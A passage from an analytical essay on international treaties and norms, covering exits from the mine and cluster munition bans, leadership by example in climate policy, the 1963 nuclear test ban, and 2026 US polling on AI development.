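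Adding praise for leaders would fill a gap in the model, because the prestige of leading is greatest when a treaty has few members, which is when disapproval is weakest. A middle-sized country plausibly also gains more prestige from a cause that the United States has refused to lead. But the great powers' absence also meant that the governments writing the ban did not have to weaken it for the states that would have given up most, and this effect is hard to separate from the gain in prestige.

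Cluster munitions give some support to the objection about states with little to lose. The convention had 112 members in September 2026, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Another 18 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and India, make the weapons or reserve the right to. Only two of the six NATO countries that border Russia, Norway and Lithuania, had joined by the time Lithuania decided to leave, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions*.

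Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland all border Russia and stayed out of the cluster munitions convention, but all four joined the mine ban. By 2026, 94 of the ban's members had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all.

The norm seems to have affected some outsiders as well, which is stronger evidence of social pressure than a signature from a state that never had mines. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026), the United States never joined but stopped making new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned kind until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid more than any other country for clearing mines elsewhere. In the benchmark an outsider does nothing extra, so something else must explain this restraint, perhaps the norm or a military judgement that the United States could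 manage without mines. The restraint ended after a change of government, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographical limits on where American forces may lay mines in December 2025.

### The states that left

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. In September 2023 it joined the other members in condemning any use of these weapons by anyone, as Just Security recalled. A year later, after its parliament approved the withdrawal by 103 votes to one, it gave notice that it was leaving. Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* quotes the defence minister, who reasoned that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them, and Russia did not. This argument from reciprocity would have been just as true when Lithuania ratified the convention in 2010, but Lithuania was now in greater danger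 of needing the weapons.

Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, although the convention's presidency reported that many countries had tried to talk it out of leaving. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least 47 countries that condemned the decision. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty.

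In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty. Finland announced in April that it planned to leave too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of the year, and Finland and Poland by February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

In the example of the 100 states, some members can leave without the whole treaty collapsing. A member that sacrifices 2 bears a burden of 2 and would face disapproval worth 5.34 from the other 89 if it left. If the threat of invasion doubles its sacrifice to 4, the burden rises to 8, and it leaves. After five such states have left, a member far from the threat still has a burden of 2 and would face disapproval worth 5.04 if it left, so it stays. The actual mine ban kept 162 members.

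The remaining members also responded more mildly to the exits than a strong norm would lead us to expect. When they met in December 2025, some acknowledged the leavers' security concerns, and the final report expressed only "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Members were firmer with Ukraine. It had announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, and they replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Leaving as a group may have made each exit easier, since it is harder to single out one government when four say the same thing at the same time.

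The withdrawal rules probably encouraged early exits. Both treaties require six months' notice, and a country that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound. Under the cluster munitions convention, it remains bound until the conflict ends (Lex International 2024). This protects the ban in wartime, but a government that fears an invasion has to withdraw before it starts.

None of the five states had reached Finnemore and Sikkink's third stage, in which nobody seriously considers breaking the norm. Yet when the war in Ukraine began in 2014, all five already belonged to the mine ban, and more than a decade had passed since that norm's cascade. Geography alone doesn't explain this, because Norway also borders Russia, and it publicly regretted Lithuania's decision.

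### Does one ratification cause another?

The dates of the five exits fit two explanations, a problem common to all research on how norms spread. Finland may have left because its neighbours had decided to, or all five states may have left because they border Russia, and would have done so whatever the others did.

*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on joining. It examines when countries ratified five treaties on the ozone layer and the climate between 1980 and 2018. The more countries had already ratified a treaty, the more likely another was to do so. This bandwagon effect was weaker when a country's institutions were much stronger or weaker than those of the existing members.

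Both findings are what a norm cascade would produce, since governments can be expected to care most about the opinion of states like themselves. But the number of ratifiers can only rise early in a treaty's life, and many other changes make ratification easier over the same period. Scientists become more certain of the damage, for example, and industry finds substitutes for the banned chemicals. Countries with similar institutions also tend to have similar economies, so they would often find a treaty worth ratifying at about the same time even if they ignored one another. Almost every country eventually ratified all five treaties, so the data are mostly about when countries ratified.

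Kassab and Zaki also found that vague treaties were less likely to attract ratifications, and that countries that ratified them emitted more carbon dioxide. The first result seems to conflict with Spilker and Koubi's finding that softer treaties attract more ratifications. With only five treaties, it is hard to separate the effect of vague wording from the effects of other differences between the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol.

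The history of women's suffrage looks more persuasive, because countries with no domestic movement adopted it once many others had. But the twenty years after 1930 include the Second World War, which may explain some of the adoptions, since Finnemore and Sikkink list major wars among the events that lead states to look for new norms. Adoption by some states can also make others less likely to follow, as Perrin and Bernauer found for countries that saw one another as competitors.

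A better test would use something that changes one state's decision without changing its neighbours' circumstances. Elections might work, since developed countries tend to put off ratification until after them. If a country's election also delayed ratification in neighbouring countries that weren't holding one, shared circumstances would be a much less likely explanation.

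## Leadership by example

If one state's decision influences another's, a government that wants an agreement might do better to act first than to wait for the agreement. That depends on how other states respond. In the benchmark they don't respond, so a leader that does more than its solo level only makes itself worse off.

The leader does worse still if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, found that other countries then do less, which cancels part of the leader's effort, and that acting first can change later negotiations in a way that raises total emissions. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, give a formula for the simplest case. If a follower's marginal benefit falls by b with each unit of the total, and its marginal cost rises by c with each unit of its own, it cuts its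 contribution by b/(b + c) for every unit the leader adds. If there are 99 followers and b is 1 percent of c, each follower cuts back by only about 0.005 units once followers have also adjusted to each other's cuts, but together they cancel about half of the leader's effort.

Markets can have the same effect without any government deciding to free-ride. When a leader burns less fossil fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If fuel supply did not respond to price at all, they would burn everything the leader had saved.

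If other countries instead add a total of r units for every unit the leader contributes, a self-interested leader contributes (1 + r)a − k. In a world of 100 states with a = 1 and k = 0, the leader contributes 3, as much as each member of the three-member treaty, if each follower adds only about 0.02 units for every unit from the leader.

Such a response deepens a treaty but does not enlarge it. If countries outside a group of potential members add r for every unit that anyone in the group contributes, each unit is worth (1 + r)a instead of a, and a cancels out of the bound on membership. Followers might respond only to treaty members and ignore a state acting alone, which would make leaving more costly. With k = 0 the bound is then

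m ≤ 2 + √(2 − 1/(1 + r)²)

which stays below 3.5 however large r is. The case for leadership therefore rests on how much more states do, and there are several reasons why r might be positive.

### Fairness between governments

A follower may reciprocate because it thinks it unfair to leave the burden to the leader. This explanation drops the premise that states care only about their own material welfare. Suppose two countries each contribute 1, and the leader then doubles its contribution to 2. If the follower values its own payoff minus half the square of the gap between the two countries' payoffs, it raises its contribution to about 1.77, and the leader gains 0.27. If the follower cares a tenth as much about the gap, it raises its contribution only to 1.15 and the leader loses 0.35, so a mild sense of fairness is not enough to make leading worthwhile.

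Laboratory experiments have produced similar results. *Leadership and International Climate Cooperation* (Schwerhoff, 2013) reviews several in which people decide how much to give to a group project. In one framed as a game about climate change, groups with a leader invested 13 percent more than groups without, but the leaders did not recover their costs. Followers gave more when the leader had volunteered and when the leader's contribution involved a real sacrifice. They gave less when players started with unequal resources, especially if nobody knew how much the others had. Countries usually volunteer to lead, which should help, but they are also very unequal. Schwerhoff accepts that there is no immediate reason why governments should behave like people in a laboratory.

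### Private information

The benchmark assumes that every state knows the costs and benefits. If only the leader knows them, its actions can inform the others, even if all the states are unitary and selfish. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) developed this idea for organisations. A team leader who benefits from the followers' effort has a reason to exaggerate how worthwhile the project is, so the followers have a reason to doubt the leader's claims. But if the leader visibly works hard, and would do so only on a good project, they can safely follow.

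Schwerhoff and colleagues apply this to two countries. Suppose that each country gains 1 for every country that adopts a climate policy, and that adoption costs either 4 or less than 1. Only the leader knows which. If the cost is 4, the leader would like to trick the other country, the follower, into adopting the policy. It could carry out a fraction κ of the policy, wait for the follower to adopt it in full, and then stop. The leader would gain 1 + κ at a cost of 4κ, so the trick benefits the leader only if κ is less than a third. The follower can therefore believe that the cost is low if the leader first carries out at least a third of the policy. If the high cost were 1.5 instead of 4, the trick would benefit the leader even if it carried out the whole policy, so nothing it did would convince the follower.

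Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, designed an experiment to separate this kind of signalling from reciprocity. They put 192 students into pairs of a leader and a follower, with new partners in each of 18 rounds. Each student could keep 40 pence or contribute it, and a contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. The free-rider problem arises when the return is 30 pence, because a contributor loses 10 pence but gives the partner 30. In some sessions only the leader knew the return, and in others both players did. Followers could see the leader's choice in half the sessions of each kind.

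| Who knew the return | Could followers see the leader's choice? | Leaders contributing at 30 pence | Followers contributing at 30 pence | Contributions per session, all returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | No | 15% | 29% | 76.75 |
| Leader only | Yes | 75% | 64% | 117.25 |
| Both | No | 16% | 27% | 86.5 |
| Both | Yes | 27% | 9% | 80.75 |

A visible leader raised contributions only when the follower did not know the return. If reciprocity were driving the results, a visible leader should also have raised them when the follower did know. Informed followers did reciprocate, but at a return of 30 pence they matched only a third of their leaders' contributions, just enough for a leader to break even. Most leaders did not contribute at that return, and when they didn't, no follower did either.

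Leadership succeeded partly because followers could not tell whether the return was 30 pence or 60. If the leader contributes in both cases, copying it is worth 45 pence on average, which is enough to make the follower contribute, although it would have refused had it known the return was 30. Governments rarely know so little. As Schwerhoff and colleagues point out, much of what is known about the cost of cutting emissions is public, so a climate leader may have little to reveal beyond how politically difficult the cuts are.

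*Leadership in Teams* (Meidinger and Villeval, 2002) concluded the opposite from another experiment, in which a leader's example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. Potters and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the same people played together repeatedly and the game was more complicated. Governments also deal with one another repeatedly, so Meidinger and Villeval's experiment may be closer to diplomacy in that respect.

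### Lower costs and proven policies

A leader can also change its followers' cost of restraint. Allowing for this means dropping the premise that a state's preferences are independent of other states' actions. In the benchmark, if each unit the leader contributes lowers every other state's cost parameter by 0.02, it also raises each of their contributions by 0.02. India's plan for large-scale solar power, for example, benefited from technology that other countries had already paid to develop.

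A leader's experience can lead a follower to contribute more even if it does not lower costs, because a cautious government does less when it is unsure of the cost. Suppose a follower would contribute 1 if it knew the cost, but under uncertainty it acts as though costs were 50 percent higher and contributes only 0.67. If watching the leader halves that margin to 25 percent, the follower contributes 0.8. This works best between countries with similar economies, because the leader's experience has to be relevant to the follower.

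Governments may also be unsure whether a policy will work. Suppose a policy costs each of two countries 3. If it works, it gives both countries a benefit of 4 for each country that adopts it, and if it fails it does nothing. With an even chance of success, a country that considers only its own adoption expects to lose 1. But a leader can expect the other country to copy a success, which doubles the expected benefit to 4, so going first is worth 1. Waiting while the other country goes first is worth 2.5, because the country that waits adopts the policy only if it has worked, so each would prefer the other to go first.

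A state can be uncertain about costs and policies, or have private information, and still be selfish and calculating. Once a follower has learned everything the leader can teach it, it still does only what serves its own interests. In the benchmark, that means a − k, with a better estimate of a or a lower k.

### Does leadership help on balance?

Schwerhoff and colleagues compare nine responses to a leader. Free-riding and the two kinds of leakage, through fuel prices and through trade, make other countries do less. The other six make them do more: reciprocity, signalling, the three kinds of learning just described, and imitation of what has become a norm. They expect leadership to work best when the leader can develop technology and design good policies, other governments find it credible, and its economy resembles those of the largest emitters. The effect of the leader's size is ambiguous.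 When a large country leads, less of the world is left to offset its cuts, but a small country needs a far more demanding policy to make the same absolute cut, so others can learn more from its example.

They suggest that the positive responses may well outweigh the leakage, but they don't settle the net effect because estimates are lacking. Their method also favours leadership in one respect. Their formula for imitation counts what a country would have contributed anyway, so it gives a response of at least 0.5 even for a country that ignores the leader.

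*Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change?* (2017) disputes an earlier article in which Schwerhoff made a similar case. It finds shortcomings in three of the proposed mechanisms (reciprocity, signalling and lower costs) and argues that free-riding and leakage may well dominate. On this view, a leader has to do more than set an example, for instance by forming a club of countries that imposes trade sanctions on non-members.

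### The spread of carbon pricing

The best evidence on whether countries follow one another's example comes from carbon pricing (carbon taxes and markets in emission permits). Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation*, studied 179 countries from 1988 onwards. They estimated how a country's chance of introducing a carbon price in a given year depended on which other countries already had one, giving more weight to countries that were nearby and had large economies. They controlled for income, growth, exports, the size of the service sector and emissions relative to national product.

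Countries were more likely to adopt a carbon price after their neighbours had. Adoption in Canada is estimated to raise the chance of adoption in the United States by 16 percent, and adoption in Japan is estimated to raise the chance in China by 10 percent. These increases are relative, so a 16 percent increase would raise a 1 percent chance of adopting in a given year to 1.16 percent.

Even so, the effects can be large for a small country whose own emissions hardly matter. In simulations starting from the policies in place in 2020, for 76 percent of the countries without a carbon price, adopting one prompted larger emission cuts abroad by 2050 than it produced at home. The global effect was more modest. The share of countries with a carbon price by 2050 was 11 percentage points higher than it would have been if countries had not influenced one another.

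Neighbours may adopt a policy at about the same time without influencing each other, so Linsenmeier and colleagues repeated the analysis with random distances between countries. The effect was no longer statistically significant, but this offers limited reassurance because the estimate was still two-thirds as large as the original, with a standard error about six times as large. The original effect also lost significance when they analysed taxes and permit markets separately.

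*Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow* (2023), a summary of the published version for policymakers, advises governments not to worry about free-riding. The study does not support advice that strong. It counts every country that has a carbon price, however low, and its simulations assume that each one cuts emissions by 1 percent a year. A government that introduces a token price because its neighbours price carbon is therefore counted, even though it is still free-riding.

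Some countries may also be responding to pressure rather than example. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, and foreign governments can keep that revenue at home by pricing carbon themselves. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and finds that those whose exports were more exposed to the charge became more likely to announce carbon pricing after the European Commission previewed it in 2019. The effect was concentrated in richer countries. The charge is closer to the trade club that Schwerhoff's critic recommends than to leadership by example.

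### Do voters care what other countries do?

Reciprocity between democracies would be more plausible if voters wanted it, but most respondents in two polls did not. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) examined a 2009 poll in the United States and 12 European countries. On average, 79 percent said that their side should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, and only 21 percent wanted to do no more than others did. A World Bank poll in 16 mostly developing countries asked people what their own country should do if other governments reached an agreement and if they did not. An average of 86 percent wanted their country to act in both cases, and 8 percent wanted it to act only if there was an agreement.

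These questions did not ask people to pay anything, and it is easy to favour doing "as much as it can". Experiments that vary the details of a policy are more informative. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer surveyed about 1,200 people in the United States and about 1,200 in India. According to Inside Science, they tested whether people preferred a climate policy that depended on other countries adopting it too, or one that punished countries for not doing their share. They did not find that voters insisted on reciprocity as firmly as politicians do. *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?* (Bernauer, Dong and colleagues, 2016) also found strong support in China for acting alone.

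If voters do not care what other countries do, a government can act first without losing support at home. But its example will not win over voters abroad, so their governments will do what they would have done anyway, as in the benchmark. Tingley and Tomz also argue that a threat to stop cutting emissions if others stop is hard to believe when the public would oppose carrying it out. They found more support for punishing polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public shaming, especially when the polluter had broken a treaty.

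One study suggests that a leading country can change public opinion abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Support for ambitious policy rose when a foreign government promised to act unconditionally, but not when it promised to act only if others did. This favours leading over bargaining, at least as a way to influence the public.

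### Acting alone to bind a successor

Governments may also lead for reasons that have little to do with followers abroad. The political scientist Johannes Urpelainen considers a green government that expects to lose office soon to a brown party. If the green government cuts emissions now, the country gains experience with clean technology, which makes later cuts cheaper. The brown party may then join an international agreement that it would otherwise have rejected.

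Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to the green party, which would sign it in any case, and early action costs 1 and is just enough to persuade the brown party to sign. Early action matters only if the brown party wins, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 25 percent. A government that was sure of staying in office could wait for the negotiations.

This argument drops the premise that the state is a single actor with fixed preferences. It resembles Harstad and Kessler's account of governments that sign treaties to bind their successors, but here the government acts before there is a treaty. Urpelainen claims only that early action makes cooperation more likely. The European Union led on climate policy before the 2009 Copenhagen conference and still could not secure a successor to Kyoto, partly because the US Senate had not passed a climate law. Urpelainen considers this compatible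 with the theory, but a claim about likelihood is difficult to test with a single case.

### When restraint gives a rival the advantage

A country that cuts emissions pays for it but does not usually make itself weaker than its rivals. Trade is a partial exception. Bernauer says that policymakers generally fear that acting alone will make their industries less competitive. In Schwerhoff and colleagues' trade model, dirty production moves from the leader to other countries. In one example, this shift offsets half of the leader's cut if foreign factories pollute as much as the leader's, and all of it if they pollute twice as much. Production does not move if the other countries cannot expand theirs.

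The problem is more serious with weapons, or with a technology such as advanced AI if being ahead brings military or economic power. The benchmark can include this advantage. Suppose two rivals have a = 3 and k = 0. The state that shows more restraint falls behind and loses something for each unit of the difference, and the state that is ahead may gain something. The rival's response depends on whether the loss from being behind or the gain from being ahead matters more to it.

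| Rival's loss per unit behind | Rival's gain per unit ahead | Rival's restraint if the leader does 1 | Rival's restraint if the leader does 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A rival that only fears falling behind matches the leader all the way from 1 to 3. A rival that values getting ahead as much as it fears falling behind ignores the leader. A rival that cares only about getting ahead takes advantage of the leader's restraint by reducing its own, and the total stays at 4.

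The leader may not know which type of rival it faces, because the first two types behave identically until somebody moves. Suppose the leader loses 2 for each unit it is behind and gains nothing from being ahead. If it goes from 1 to 3, it is 8 better off if the rival follows and 2 worse off if the rival stays put, so moving is worthwhile if the rival is more than 20 percent likely to follow. If the leader loses 5 for each unit it is behind, that chance must be above 50 percent. The leader can risk less by moving in small steps and waiting to be matched each time, but only if it can see what its rival does.

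## Public fear and the nuclear test ban

In the 1950s, each nuclear power worried that a halt to weapons tests would let its rivals get ahead, while the public grew increasingly afraid of the tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. If public fear of a technology can produce an agreement between rivals, there should be signs of it in the history of this treaty.

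### From Bravo to the moratorium

On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them.

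*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how the danger reached Americans over the next few years, with radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and radioactive strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia and genetic damage. Adlai Stevenson raised the issue in his 1956 presidential campaign, and in November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) announced itself with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. Another of its advertisements showed the famous paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the testing moratorium then in force.

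The Soviet Union moved first toward that moratorium, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through more tests before the halt began on 31 October. There were 116 tests that year, up from 55 in 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

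Eisenhower's government worried about opinion abroad as well as at home. In 1954 he complained to his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned in April 1958 that the country could lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain if it refused to take arms control measures.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf gives protest much of the credit for bringing the United States to test ban negotiations. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) summarizes the findings of his 1998 book, *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*. Knopf found that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as Atoms for Peace, and that protest in the United States and abroad led his government to give priority to limits on testing. Protesters had little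 influence over the terms once serious negotiations began, but they could help again at the end by supporting ratification.

Putnam's two-level game starts with the negotiations, so it leaves out the period before them, when Knopf finds protest most effective. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, criticises Putnam for this omission. After reviewing more than 500 opinion surveys, he proposes a scale of how much public support is needed to change arms control policy. Support below 50 percent rarely influences decisions, 60 to 69 percent can overcome powerful opponents inside the government, and 70 to 79 percent makes the political system act.

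On that scale, 77 percent should have been enough to keep the moratorium going. It may have helped on the American side, since neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy resumed testing first, despite constant pressure from the Pentagon. But American voters had no influence over the Soviet military, which was pressing Khrushchev to resume. He resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and Kennedy followed within weeks. The two countries carried out 244 tests in 1961 and 1962.

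### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The negotiators had spent years trying to ban every kind of test. The main obstacle was that small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union and at first asked for about 20 visits a year. It later lowered its request to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

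American fears of cheating rested partly on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, an Air Force office concluded that such explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so secret that the error became known only years later. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* reports that opponents of a ban also exaggerated how well the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion in a deep cavern, claiming a reduction by a factor of 300.

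A ban on everything except underground tests avoided the dispute, because no inspector had to enter the Soviet Union. The idea came from inside the American government, not from the peace movement. In January 1959 John McCone, who ran the nuclear weapons programme as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed much the same thing because he was worried about the country's nuclear position. Eisenhower offered a version of it that April. Khrushchev rejected it and similar proposals until the late spring of 1963.

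It is less certain why Khrushchev changed his mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to war and made both leaders more interested in a treaty. The crisis helps explain the timing, but talks on a complete ban failed afterward, once again over inspections. Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963 also helped, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt.

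Both governments also wanted to stop countries outside the talks from getting the bomb, which gave them a reason to cooperate. Kennedy was especially worried about China, and the Soviet Union about West Germany. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling bitterly.

These explanations are compatible with Knopf's. Public fear made testing the subject of the negotiations, the dispute over inspections limited what the treaty could cover, and the missile crisis and the quarrel with China help explain why the governments finally signed. The public's influence on the decision to ban atmospheric tests in particular is harder to judge, because these tests produced the most fallout and were also the easiest to detect from a distance. Banning them therefore addressed both the public's fear of fallout and the military's concern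 about undetected cheating.

### What the treaty changed

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it, had agreed to accept it if the White House met their demands on future testing and on monitoring. As in the earlier example of a reluctant legislature, a domestic veto made the agreement shallower but did not prevent it.

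The treaty was a success for public health. A 2001 study by American government health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The three original signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. Underground explosions still leaked some radioactive material, but far less of it reached people's food.

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. According to the Arms Control Association's figures, the three countries carried out 591 tests through 1963 and 1,199 from 1964 until the last of them stopped in 1992. The average rose from about 31 a year to about 41. Boyer adds that both superpowers kept developing and deploying new nuclear weapons rapidly.

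More than a hundred countries eventually signed, but most had no weapons to test, as with many early members of the Mine Ban Treaty. France and China did not join. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect. Most of France's 50 atmospheric tests and all 23 of China's came after 1963.

Free-riding among many states does not explain why the treaty was so shallow. Only three countries were testing when the talks began, and three states can sustain an agreement on full terms in the benchmark model. But the model assumes that each state can see whether the others comply and that none gains a military advantage from another's restraint.

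### Less fallout or fewer weapons?

Moving the tests underground addressed the public's complaint about fallout and did little harm to the weapons programmes. Suppose that a test is worth 5 to a government for developing weapons, that voters' anger about fallout reduces the government's payoff by 6, and that testing underground avoids the fallout but reduces the payoff by 2. The table shows the government's payoff from each choice.

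| What the public fears | Test in the atmosphere | Test underground | Stop testing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | −1 | 3 | 0 | Underground |
| Fallout, twice as strongly | −7 | 3 | 0 | Underground |
| Fallout, and new weapons at a cost of 4 per test | −5 | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| The same, but fear of a rival raises a test's value to 8 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Underground |

Public fear of fallout, however strong, does not make the government stop testing, because the government can remove the fallout and keep testing. It stops only if people also object strongly enough to the weapons themselves. If people then become more afraid of the rival, the government resumes testing.

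In 1963, SANE's leaders wanted an end to the arms race, and thousands had come to hear speakers demand one at Madison Square Garden in May 1960. But the movement collapsed after the test ban gave it part of what it wanted. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965.

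The collapse of the movement suggests that many people had mainly wanted an end to the fallout, since those who mainly wanted fewer weapons still had reason to protest. The polls complicate this explanation because they asked about war, which reducing fallout in milk does not prevent. People may also have stopped worrying because war seemed less likely after relations with Moscow improved following the missile crisis.

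They may not have known how little the treaty limited, either. Graham finds that Americans were about twice as likely to know about nuclear weapons as about arms control negotiations and agreements. Many newspapers and politicians also welcomed the treaty as a first step towards disarmament, which would have made it easy to assume the problem was being solved.

### The freeze movement

In the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze campaign, a mass movement in the United States, wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Tests were already underground by then, so the government could not satisfy the campaign by removing a visible harm.

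The campaign never won a freeze, but Knopf, who took part in it as a student, concludes that its pressure led President Reagan to agree to talks earlier than he had planned. Reagan had wanted to finish a large programme of new weapons before negotiating. Weapons testing did not slow down, and the United States carried out 16 tests in 1981 and 18 in each of the next three years.

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also tested the effect of protest statistically and found that it was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. This is good evidence that public fear can lead a government to seek talks, but agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than agreeing to limits.

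It is also evidence about only one side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) reports the objection that disarmament campaigns put much more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. In the benchmark, a campaign in one country gives its rival no reason to do more.

In *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on peace movements that worked across borders, Evangelista argues that outsiders could influence Soviet policy by another route. Scientists and doctors who met Western colleagues at gatherings such as the Pugwash conferences brought information and ideas into a closed society, and at times helped moderates prevail over hard-liners. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he writes that popular activism favoured restraint mainly in the United States, while respected scientists had privileged access to leaders in the Soviet Union. This partly answers the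 objection about dictatorships, but the Kremlin was receiving expert advice, which a leader could ignore without losing an election.

Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* covers Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop Soviet testing in July 1985. Abrams (2001), in a review of the book, credits the decision partly to these scientists and campaigners. Like Khrushchev in 1958, Gorbachev acted first, but this time the United States did not follow. It carried out 14 tests in 1986, while the Soviet Union carried out none, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. Reagan was less interested in a test ban than Eisenhower had been, and that may be enough to explain the difference. But Eisenhower had also faced pressure from people afraid of fallout, and underground tests caused much less of that fear.

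### The missile gap

While some Americans marched against the bomb, others demanded more missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, a month before SANE's first advertisement. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also ahead in long-range missiles. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election, and soon after taking office he sped up the American missile programme. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. The build-up continued anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

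Fear of Soviet missiles contributed to the programme by making it easier to defend, though the armed forces and their suppliers also wanted the weapons. The mistaken earthquake estimates similarly weakened the case for a complete test ban. Both errors made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was.

Public fear of a technology tends to push a government to do less with it, while fear of an adversary tends to push the government to keep up, at least while people cannot tell whether the adversary has stopped. Boyer reports that American opposition to nuclear testing fell when tension with the Soviet Union rose, and grew again when tension eased.

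The pattern has exceptions. The freeze movement grew while relations with Moscow were bad, perhaps because its supporters thought their own government's new weapons were adding to the danger. Fear that China or West Germany would get the bomb helped bring Washington and Moscow together. And people who distrust a rival can still support a treaty if they can check the rival's compliance, as they could with atmospheric tests. A poll showing widespread fear of AI would be weak evidence about the prospects for a treaty unless it also showed whether people were more afraid of the technology or of a foreign rival getting ahead in it.

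## The domestic politics of AI safety

A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, comes close to comparing Americans' fear of AI with their fear of a rival. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly less than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people rated each goal separately, so those who cared about both human control and competing with China did not have to say which mattered more.

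### What Americans tell pollsters

The same poll found that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too quickly in the United States, while 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. The poll sampled 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, chose "too quickly". The parties also agree about human control, workers and innovation, but they differ sharply on how much competition with other countries should matter.

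Other polls that autumn point the same way, though the numbers vary with the question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. In October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

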